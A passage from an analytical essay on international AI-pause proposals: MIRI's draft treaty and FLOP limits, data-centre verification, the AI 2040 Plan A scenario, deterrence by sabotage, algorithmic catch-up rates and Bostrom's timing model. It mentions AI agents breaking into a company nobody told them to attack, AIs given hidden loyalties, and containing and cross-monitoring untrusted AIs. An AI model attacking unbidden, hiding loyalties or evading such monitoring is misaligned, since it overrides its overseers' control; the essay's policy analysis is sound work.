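| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | The best path, though difficult to set up |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | Too dangerous |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium | Too dangerous, and unlikely to last |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Possibly unstable, and could lead to war |

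A national project would race to superintelligence and try to use it to control AI development everywhere. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper argues that even an American victory wouldn't last, because the misaligned models would end up with the power. Under light-touch regulation, companies would mostly decide for themselves, much as they did in April 2026. MIRI expects governments to intervene as AI becomes more important to their armed forces and economies. It also doubts that better defences could make up for the spread of powerful models, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

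A threat of sabotage, similar to mutually assured AI malfunction, works only if each country can see what its rivals are doing and strike in time. Countries might still build dangerous AI for economic reasons.

The ratings are judgements, and they are somewhat too favourable to a halt because they apply only to one that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate disadvantage and say they are assuming it's politically possible. If China signed an agreement and then secretly built superintelligence, a halt could end with the same loss of control as a race.

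### What the draft treaty would ban

Members of the US Congress had asked Yudkowsky and Soares what legislation would help, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. They present their draft as an illustration and stress that they aren't policymakers. Scher and colleagues published a full proposal in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the proposal's fifteen articles one by one.

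Countries that signed couldn't develop or deploy superintelligence, or let anyone in their territory work towards it. Because nobody can measure directly how close a project is, the treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP:

- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no approval.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
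- Post-training, or further training of an existing model, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty allows exceptions for some specialised training, such as for medicine.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the legal maximum. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule quite easily, but not the main ban.

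Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If this continued, the cluster size that inspectors had to watch would shrink from 16 chips to less than one in about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. A breakthrough could lower the threshold much faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of seven.

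The treaty therefore restricts research too, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train a model across scattered computers. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They would still allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025. If AI can do more of the research, a secret project needs fewer experts, so fewer people might report it.

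### How countries would verify and enforce it

Inspectors would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption and intelligence gathering. New chips are easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run on site, and the treaty's technical body could pause a run it found concerning.

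The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides unanimously. According to MIRI's summary, the council's decisions include whether to approve short-notice inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities, although a refusal would itself be suspicious. The treaty also commits both countries to using their own intelligence services to monitor each other.

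A country would have five days to answer an accusation. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out limited cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, including those of countries outside the treaty. Members would have to limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly, and stop when the dangerous work stopped.

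MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack such facilities anyway, and that the treaty gives them other options to try first. That is plausible, but a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret superintelligence project could start a war, so reliable evidence is extremely important.

A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, during which the other members could make sure it didn't keep the ability to build superintelligence. If the treaty required countries to dismantle their chips and chip factories, one that broke the rules might need a decade or more to build superintelligence. It might need much less time under the proposed treaty, which lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues allowed this to preserve safe uses of AI and make the treaty easier to accept.

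MIRI expects countries to adopt these measures in stages. They would first track chips and research at home and promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication between officials and give notice of major training runs, and finally negotiate binding limits. The hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is a small step of this kind.

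### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Strong controls on misuse would also have to be in place, and a cautious, globally monitored project would have to do the development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Barnett and Scher imagine something like CERN, the international physics laboratory, slowly building advanced AI.

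Regulators may find it hard to tell when researchers have met these conditions, since MIRI fears solutions that are convincing but mistaken. Partly for this reason, Soares has proposed making people smarter, for example by emulating human brains on computers, instead of trying to design superintelligence from scratch. He and Yudkowsky believe that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability.

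In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would be far easier to trust than an AI because they would share ordinary human emotions and motives. The plan gives enhanced people the job that laboratories want to give early trustworthy AI.

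Yudkowsky and Soares accept, though, that a small group with this much ability might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They also say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. If the enhancement worked only on embryos, for example, the researchers would need about twenty years to grow up before they could start, so the halt would have to last for decades.

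Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhancement could succeed during a race, because even very gifted researchers would need years or decades. They want governments to shut down the AI companies first. They regard enhancement as the most promising of several things to try afterwards, so people who dislike the idea can still support the halt.

By itself, the halt would only delay superintelligence, though for a long time. MIRI says that the agreement "buys the world breathing room", and Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its disadvantages. If it collapsed after fifteen years without progress on alignment, the danger would be at least as great as before, because countries would still have chips and might have more of them. Scher and colleagues say leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence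 themselves.

The halt could lead to lasting security if researchers, enhanced or not, used the time to learn how to build an aligned superintelligence. MIRI's plan would then have the same end result as the laboratories' plans, but with a treaty already restraining less careful rivals.

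## Using early AI to make a long pause hold

A treaty like MIRI's would have to last for years between governments that expect each other to cheat. Early trustworthy AI would probably help most by checking what happens inside rivals' data centres.

A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Telling the two apart requires examining the computation itself, and there is far too much of it for people to read.

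### Inspecting a data centre without learning its secrets

No company wants a rival country's inspectors to read its code or its customers' data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how inspectors could check a company's computing without reading either. A device called a network tap copies the data that passes between chips. The operator keeps these records and gives the inspectors only signed hashes, which are short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. Later the inspectors pick some records at random, and the operator must put the originals into a sealed evaluation environment. This environment repeats the computation and releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the answer could be whether the chips were training a model or running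 one, or whether they ran only approved models.

If a share f of the records conceals forbidden work, and inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 500 checks, they would have a 99 per cent chance of catching an operator who hid forbidden work in 1 per cent of the records. If the work were in only one record in 10,000, their chance would be about 5 per cent, but cheating on so small a scale would gain the operator very little computing power. The calculation assumes that the tap records everything, and it does not cover chips that a government has hidden elsewhere.

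AI could let inspectors answer a wider range of questions. A simple program can confirm that a model is on an approved list, but it takes something closer to an expert to judge whether an unfamiliar experiment is safety research or an attempt to train a stronger model. A human expert would remember the secrets they saw, whereas the two sides could delete an AI inspector after it had read everything inside the sealed environment and given its verdict. However, each government would have to believe that the other hadn't given the inspector hidden loyalties. Meeting that standard is harder than satisfying the company that built the inspector, so this use of AI also needs some progress on alignment, though for a much weaker system than a superintelligence.

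So far, most of this exists as designs. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved engineering problems, such as whether light signals need amplifying after a tap splits them and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. Cankaya wants demonstrations and pilots, starting with equipment that restricts an existing data centre to running models. Scott Alexander, who recently recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one or two years to get ready. It doesn't look expensive, based on 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project. The interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent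 of the cost of each new data centre.

### Negotiation, forecasting and enforcement

Negotiation today is mostly human diplomacy. Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre at a Beijing university, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019. Official contact is much newer and less extensive, and its main result is the incident hotline agreed in September. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it presents as modest and pragmatic. An AI negotiator might speed up such talks, but a lack of ideas for treaty clauses doesn't seem to be why they are slow.

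Forecasting tools also exist, but they have no audience that would change course because of them. A government would need to trust a forecast that racing leads to disaster enough to give up its lead before a disaster proved the forecast right.

Enforcement is further along. Carlsmith's list of possible uses for AI includes cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into a company that nobody told them to attack. Cyberattacks are thus the enforcement tool that has advanced fastest, but they are also the most likely to frighten a government that is deciding whether to trust its rival.

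### Whether governments lack the means or the will

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the obstacle isn't technology. Carlsmith partly agrees, calling political will "the first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint, but he doesn't think today's level of will is fixed. He takes an example from Yudkowsky and Soares: once the Allies took the threat seriously in the Second World War, they mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars.

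How much AI can help depends on why governments refuse to pause. They may not believe in the danger, or they may believe in it but expect their rival to rush ahead anyway. Carlsmith uses a simple model of a two-country race to show how much the second case differs from an ordinary arms race. Suppose a government thinks the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, the government has a strong reason to rush too. If the rival goes slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and winning may not be worth that.

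Whether it is worth it depends on how one values the outcomes. The table uses invented values: 0 for extinction, 1 for a world led by one's own country, 0.5 for a world led by the rival, and 0.75 for a shared order. It assumes that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to get there first.

| Expected value for one country | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
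| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to give up the hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. With these values, a country should go slowly if it thinks there is more than about a 46 per cent chance that its rival will too. Good verification could raise a government's confidence above that threshold. Constant talk about how the other side will obviously defect could lower it below the threshold, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

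The model also shows that verification doesn't help when a government thinks the risk of extinction is zero in every case. That government values rushing alone at 1 and a shared slowdown at only 0.75, so it will rush however well it can see inside its rival's data centres. Carlsmith grants that a player like this makes the situation worse than a stag hunt, and in one way worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because it wouldn't even want a deal that bound everyone.

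### Plan A, from the deal to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slowdown that uses early AI throughout, in a detailed year-by-year story. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions while other countries follow their own interests, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

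In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and the United States then offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares some American fears and because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie. Both countries declare their data centres and halt new training runs while they negotiate. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, mostly through customer records. The authors expect this tracing to find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips, which go into licensed data centres that the other country can inspect.

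Training then resumes under four principles that Kokotajlo set out in the interview:

- **Buying time.** The deal prohibits intelligence explosions, or very rapid recursive self-improvement. Both countries raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing. Customers' conversations stay private.
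- **Broad diffusion.** Several companies in several countries are allowed to reach the frontier.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have built since it began.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for the second principle in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The proposed transparency doesn't extend to publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the reason. On the scenario's default course, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months, so a secret project that obtained the weights of an expert-level AI could reach superintelligence very quickly.

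In the mid-2030s both countries pause AI development at about the level of the greatest human experts, and early AI does most of its work during this pause. It takes over most jobs, and a dividend supports the people who lost them. Billions of copies work on alignment. Because these AIs may not be aligned at first, people keep them in guarded data centres with connections so narrow that copying a model out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. People first use this supervised labour to make the AIs trustworthy enough for harder research, then give them the main problem. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it. A billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do so in a few years.

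Alexander gives several reasons against a longer pause, mostly to do with the deal itself. Arms control agreements tend to fail within a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The untraced 1.5 per cent of chips might let a secret project reach superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make such a project easier to hide.

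The authors contrast this with Plan S, for "shut it all down", to which they are fairly sympathetic. They say Plan S is preferable if one expects the deal to be stable and doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety. But they think even a well-implemented Plan S would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. That is a judgement about politics. The choice depends at least as much on how much AI can help with alignment, and MIRI disagrees with them about that.

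### What could go wrong with the deal

Plan A lets computing power keep growing during the slowdown, which is its most worrying feature. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the total would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, the intelligence explosion it had prevented could happen much faster than it would have in 2030.

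The scenario relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to make the pause hold. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without invading its homeland. If American forces moved on the Canadian sites, China would destroy its own chips to keep America from taking them. But the destruction has to be almost complete. If computing power has grown ten-thousandfold, destroying 99 per cent of it still leaves a hundred times as much as at the start. A country that expected a crisis might also try to move its chips first. In a supplement to the scenario, Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if verification and destruction are both reliable and scaling quickly has large benefits.

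Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can show whether both sides are keeping a bargain, but can't settle how to divide the gains. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, so China might accept it, but Washington might not for the same reason. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This seems right to me, and the scenario avoids the problem mainly by assuming a wise American government. *AI 2040* itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

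They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Combining these estimates gives a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. They worry most about a harmful AI design getting through every safeguard, which no amount of trust between governments would prevent.

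Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

### If there is no deal

In the scenario's alternative stories, talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Plan B follows, in which the United States uses up some of its lead to work on safety and tries to hold China back, possibly by sabotaging Chinese AI. Under Plan C, it uses up some of its lead on safety work without escalating against China, and under Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can.

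Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's six authors according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, had used the same letters slightly differently in 2025. He used them to sort strategies for dealing with misalignment by how much political will there is, and therefore how much time.

| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | *AI 2040*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement gives about ten years | A verified deal with China delays superintelligence to 2040 |
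| B | The US government makes a longer American lead a top priority, giving one to three years | America slows a little and works to degrade Chinese AI |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead of some months on safety | Modest regulation costs America no more than a few months |
| D | The leading company won't spend its lead, so a small group of concerned staff do what they can | Companies race through the intelligence explosion |

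Greenblatt's version is a guide to preparing for whichever situation one ends up in, so no one has to rely entirely on a treaty. The job for early AI differs a lot between these situations. Over ten years, it could monitor an agreement and do a great deal of alignment research. With only a few months, it would have to concentrate on making the next model safe, and a new inspection system would probably be ready too late to help.

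### Restraint by threat or by superiority

Carlsmith places international restraint on a spectrum from fully voluntary to imposed by one country. Two well-known proposals need much less agreement than Plan A.

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or deterrence by sabotage, is a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. If one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. The proposal is attractive because it needs no formal agreement, and Carlsmith considers it a serious advantage that such a system could grow out of existing rivalries. He still finds it "dangerously unstable", partly because better defences would undermine it.

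The threat could also fail because of poor intelligence, if a rival missed a small project or bombed a harmless one. Early AI could improve detection, but it would also help each country hide and protect its own work. Even a successful threat keeps the danger away only while every side can still carry it out, and it doesn't produce a way to build superintelligence safely.

The other proposal is the "entente" that Amodei described in 2024. As Carlsmith quotes it, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would pressure other countries with military superiority achieved through AI, and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they joined. A coalition that strong could also enforce a slowdown, though Amodei wasn't writing mainly about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed something similar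 that year, in which America would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

This strategy is risky because the coalition has to race before it can restrain anyone. In Carlsmith's example, a country that wins by rushing still faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction. The strategy therefore reduces that risk only if the coalition gains a long enough lead to stop short of superintelligence, and then stops. Its rivals would see this coming and might attack while they still could. By 2026 Amodei was asking democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments where they could verify compliance, a considerable move towards the voluntary end of the spectrum.

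### Who would control the restraint

The most serious objection to a long pause is that enforcement strong enough to maintain the pause could also help someone take power or keep it permanently. Carlsmith calls this one of his central concerns.

His reasoning starts from the enormous commercial and military pressure that a pause has to withstand. The body that enforces it may therefore need to be more intrusive than any existing arms control regime. This is manageable within one country, where an AI regulator could certify models without building any, as the American aviation regulator does with aircraft. Rival powers have no neutral body to play that role. Their governments may therefore merge their work into a single project, or one state may use AI-powered military superiority to impose the rules. Either way, the people who decide what everyone else may build would also control the most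 powerful AI.

Searching for secret research makes this worse. Carlsmith thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out hidden work on algorithms would be much scarier than monitoring chips. Early AI would also make such surveillance easier, because an AI can read millions of messages without needing thousands of officials, who might refuse an order or tell a journalist. A government with such powers could justify them as safety measures for decades, and the result might be the unrecoverable dystopia on Ord's list.

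The power also might not stay where the plan put it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that no version of the scenario has the American government taking over the AI companies, and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it under private control.

As safeguards, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses so that powers expire. Plan A already includes some of these safeguards. Each country regulates its own companies while others watch, so there is no single global regulator. Publishing the research would make it harder for a company or president to give AI hidden loyalties. A verification system that shows inspectors only agreed answers also gives them less information to abuse.

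Sunset clauses are a harder case because they stop a regime from entrenching itself but also give every member a regular chance to end the pause. Stronger protection against tyranny therefore makes the pause less durable. A tolerable compromise might be to require members to renew particular powers, such as searches of researchers' messages, while limits on chips stay in force.

Supporters of restraint reply that an unrestrained race concentrates power too. Kokotajlo expects that one to three companies could end up doing nearly all the world's work with AI whose values they chose in secret. Slight biases in their chatbots might swing elections without anyone noticing, and eventually AI would command armies of robots. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator. Carlsmith adds that a slowdown could give countries time to adapt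 their checks and balances, and that even governments unconcerned about alignment might join one to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

This reply is a good defense of a deal between several powers that can each walk away, but a much weaker defense of the entente, or of any plan in which one coalition first becomes strong enough to overrule everybody else. Carlsmith's worry extends to democratic coalitions, and he thinks people whose main concern is alignment shouldn't assume that restraint also helps with concentrated power. Plan A has some of the same problem, because two governments would decide how capable everyone's AI may be, while the other countries would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

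In the scenario, people hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government to AIs around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. Human leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. A treaty enforced this way would no longer depend on the next election, and Alexander says the AIs could then take until 2100 to develop superintelligence if they needed to. But if people were wrong about the alignment, they would have given up the means of correcting the mistake.

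## How long a pause could last and what delay costs

Alexander suggests that a treaty enforced by aligned AIs might hold until 2100. If people instead enforced a pause by counting chips, it would weaken every year, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

### How better algorithms wear down a limit

Suppose the leading developer stops, while a secret project carries on with a share s of the leader's computing power. If the project's algorithms become g times as efficient every year, it reaches the paused frontier after t years, where

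t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

For example, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up once its algorithms are ten times as efficient as the leader's were.

Estimates of g range from about 2.8 to 60. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.8. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put g at about 6, based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, also counting improvements in post-training.

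| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, top of the range | 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of capability with less computing power, which is what a secret project would try to do. But it is probably too high, partly because newer models may have had more practice on material that resembles the benchmarks. The other figures are uncertain too. When Epoch measured the gains directly from pairs of models, the results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and Epoch considered the method quite unreliable. Even the 95 per cent confidence interval from Ho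 and colleagues, a halving every 5 to 14 months, means that a project with 1 per cent of the leader's computing power could need between 2.8 and 7.8 years.

By the same formula, a pause can last T years only if every secret project's share of the leader's computing power stays below 1/gᵀ. At the slowest of the three rates, that limit is about 1/33,000 for a ten-year pause and about one billionth for a twenty-year pause. *AI 2040* expects 1.5 per cent of chips to go untraced, and a project with that share of the leader's computing power would catch up in about four years. Buterin's proposed soft pause, which would cut everyone's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, would wear off as quickly as the table shows.

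If the secret project caught up with the paused frontier, the result would not necessarily be a disaster, since the leader presumably stopped before its models became too dangerous. If dangerous AI needs ten times as much computing power as the paused frontier did, the project would need another 2.2 years at the slowest rate.

### Why the real rate could be lower or higher

Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and they have less computing power for experiments. A secret project would be short of both. If its research went at half the historical pace, 4.4 years would become almost nine.

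A small project might also gain less from each new idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that better algorithms have helped much less at small scales. In training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, they may have made models only 20 times as efficient, which is less than the improvement in hardware. But that is a tiny amount of computation, and even MIRI's treaty would let anyone use a million times as much without approval. The finding therefore offers little reassurance about a project with 1 per cent of a leading laboratory's chips.

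The same research found that progress comes in leaps. At the scale of 2023's models, the switch from an older design to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale). A regime could therefore hold for years and then fail within months because of one new idea. If inspectors adjusted their limits to a smooth trend, the limits would be too strict most of the time and far too lenient after a leap.

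According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the improvement in AI may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would not cover a large source of that improvement.

Hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. A secret project that could keep replacing its chips would need about 3.5 years instead of 4.4.

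Automated research could shorten the time much more, because improving algorithms is largely intellectual work that AI may learn to do relatively early. If AI doubled the pace of a secret project's research, the time would fall from 4.4 years to 2.2. A halt that lets people keep using existing models, as MIRI's does, leaves those models available to secret projects, and the later the halt begins, the better the models will be at research.

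### What fits into a few years

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophically dangerous AI "at least for a few years, and potentially for decently longer". He calls the difficulty of restricting research on algorithms a serious and possibly fatal barrier to a pause of several decades. He relies on the rate of growth in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues found. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, a three-year pause requires keeping every secret project below about half a per cent of the leader's computing power. His estimate of at least a few years is still reasonable, but only for a coalition that can find nearly all the chips.

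Carlsmith is more hopeful about what one government can do at home, since governments already forbid some kinds of biological and chemical weapons research with fair success. Governments would find it much harder to be confident that a rival isn't running a secret programme. If each expects the other to keep improving its algorithms in secret, each has a reason to do the same. The race would then continue where inspectors can't see it, even if both governments have stopped building data centres. Carlsmith worries that countries will predict that this will eventually end the agreement, and so may break it early or never sign it.

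A pause of a few years is long enough for some plans but not others. Carlsmith expects that biologically enhancing human brains and then waiting for the enhanced people to solve alignment would take more than a decade. Emulating brains on computers would avoid the slowness of biological thought, but fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and he believes trustworthy emulations are still far away. AI could speed up that research, though much of it depends on slow experiments on real brains. He prefers automated alignment research partly because it is more likely to produce results before the pause fails.

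### Ending a pause without giving away secrets

If a pause is supposed to end in safe development, someone has to decide when the next step is safe enough, which is called green-lighting. Within one country, a regulator's staff could read a company's safety case, keep the company's secrets from competitors, and approve or reject the next model.

Carlsmith doubts that rival countries could do the same. Suppose the United States has to convince an international body that it can safely train a stronger model. The evidence may reveal a lot about how the model works. If some of the body's staff come from China, or secretly work for it, American officials will assume that the Chinese government will soon have all of that evidence. China would have the same worry about American staff.

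A leak would also shorten the pause, because the evidence meant to show that ending it is safe could help someone to break it. If the file contained a training method ten times as efficient as the one a secret project was using, the project would save 2.2 years at the slowest rate in the table.

Countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms, even if the agreement later collapsed. They could agree to stop without a procedure for starting again, which is easier to negotiate but leaves no orderly way to end the pause. Or one coalition could impose the pause on everyone else and judge only its own models, which would keep its secrets safe but concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears.

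He also mentions more neutral evaluators and AI-assisted verification. An AI could perhaps read a safety case in the kind of sealed environment engineers have designed for inspecting data centres, and release only a verdict. But both governments would then have to accept the verdict without seeing the reasons. Because a safety case rests partly on disputed conceptual arguments, they would have to trust the AI's judgement as well as its loyalty.

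A pause might also continue because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. Even people acting in good faith would find it hard to meet MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt, such as agreement among experts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says there is a considerable chance that society would impose a de facto ban and never lift it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who always means to get into the cold water, but not yet. He thinks competition would usually prevent such postponement, so the risk is greatest under a single international authority with wide discretion, which is roughly what a very durable pause would need.

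### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Even a pause that works perfectly could mean more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers, therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a risky operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

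His simplest model considers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97 per cent. This startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

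But people can also wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p and declines continuously at a rate r, while m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) × ln(p × (m + r) / (m − n))

or immediately, if this comes out at zero or less. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting about eight months if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it halves each year. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless in most cases, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

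The best launch date can shift by decades depending on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its value each year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people also care 3 per cent less about each successive year, waiting 29 years is best. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as well, launching at once is best again. Nobody could responsibly use such a sensitive model to set a date, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

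Bostrom's argument about when to pause is stronger. Once the first system of this kind exists, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their work, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects this to bring a burst of progress over weeks or months, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. Carlsmith similarly argues for saving a limited amount of restraint for the sweet spot, and both plans require a developer that can stop at the last moment. Bostrom likes pauses in which a leading company uses up its own lead, because they end by themselves, but he notes that such leads are only a few months.

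In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration he takes Bostrom to be arguing for "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for speed, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse concern for existing people alone as his overall view, but that it may be part of a sound view and is worth examining separately. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but leaving out everyone who might live in the future removes the main reason for regarding extinction as worse than a very large number of deaths.

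### Carlsmith's reply and a worked example

Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, but he accepts that waiting exposes civilisation to other dangers, much as it exposes individuals to disease. He considers delay worthwhile as long as each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than the relevant background risk. For individuals, this is the average risk of death, about 0.75 per cent a year, since roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. For civilisation, it is the existential risk from other causes, which he puts at 0.1 per cent a year. He thinks delay would easily meet this test for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

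Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, which he gets by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith considers this much too high. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's lower figure is better, because it counts the people who would die during the delay. Over several decades, however, the people alive today would grow old, and their death rate would rise to Bostrom's figure and beyond.

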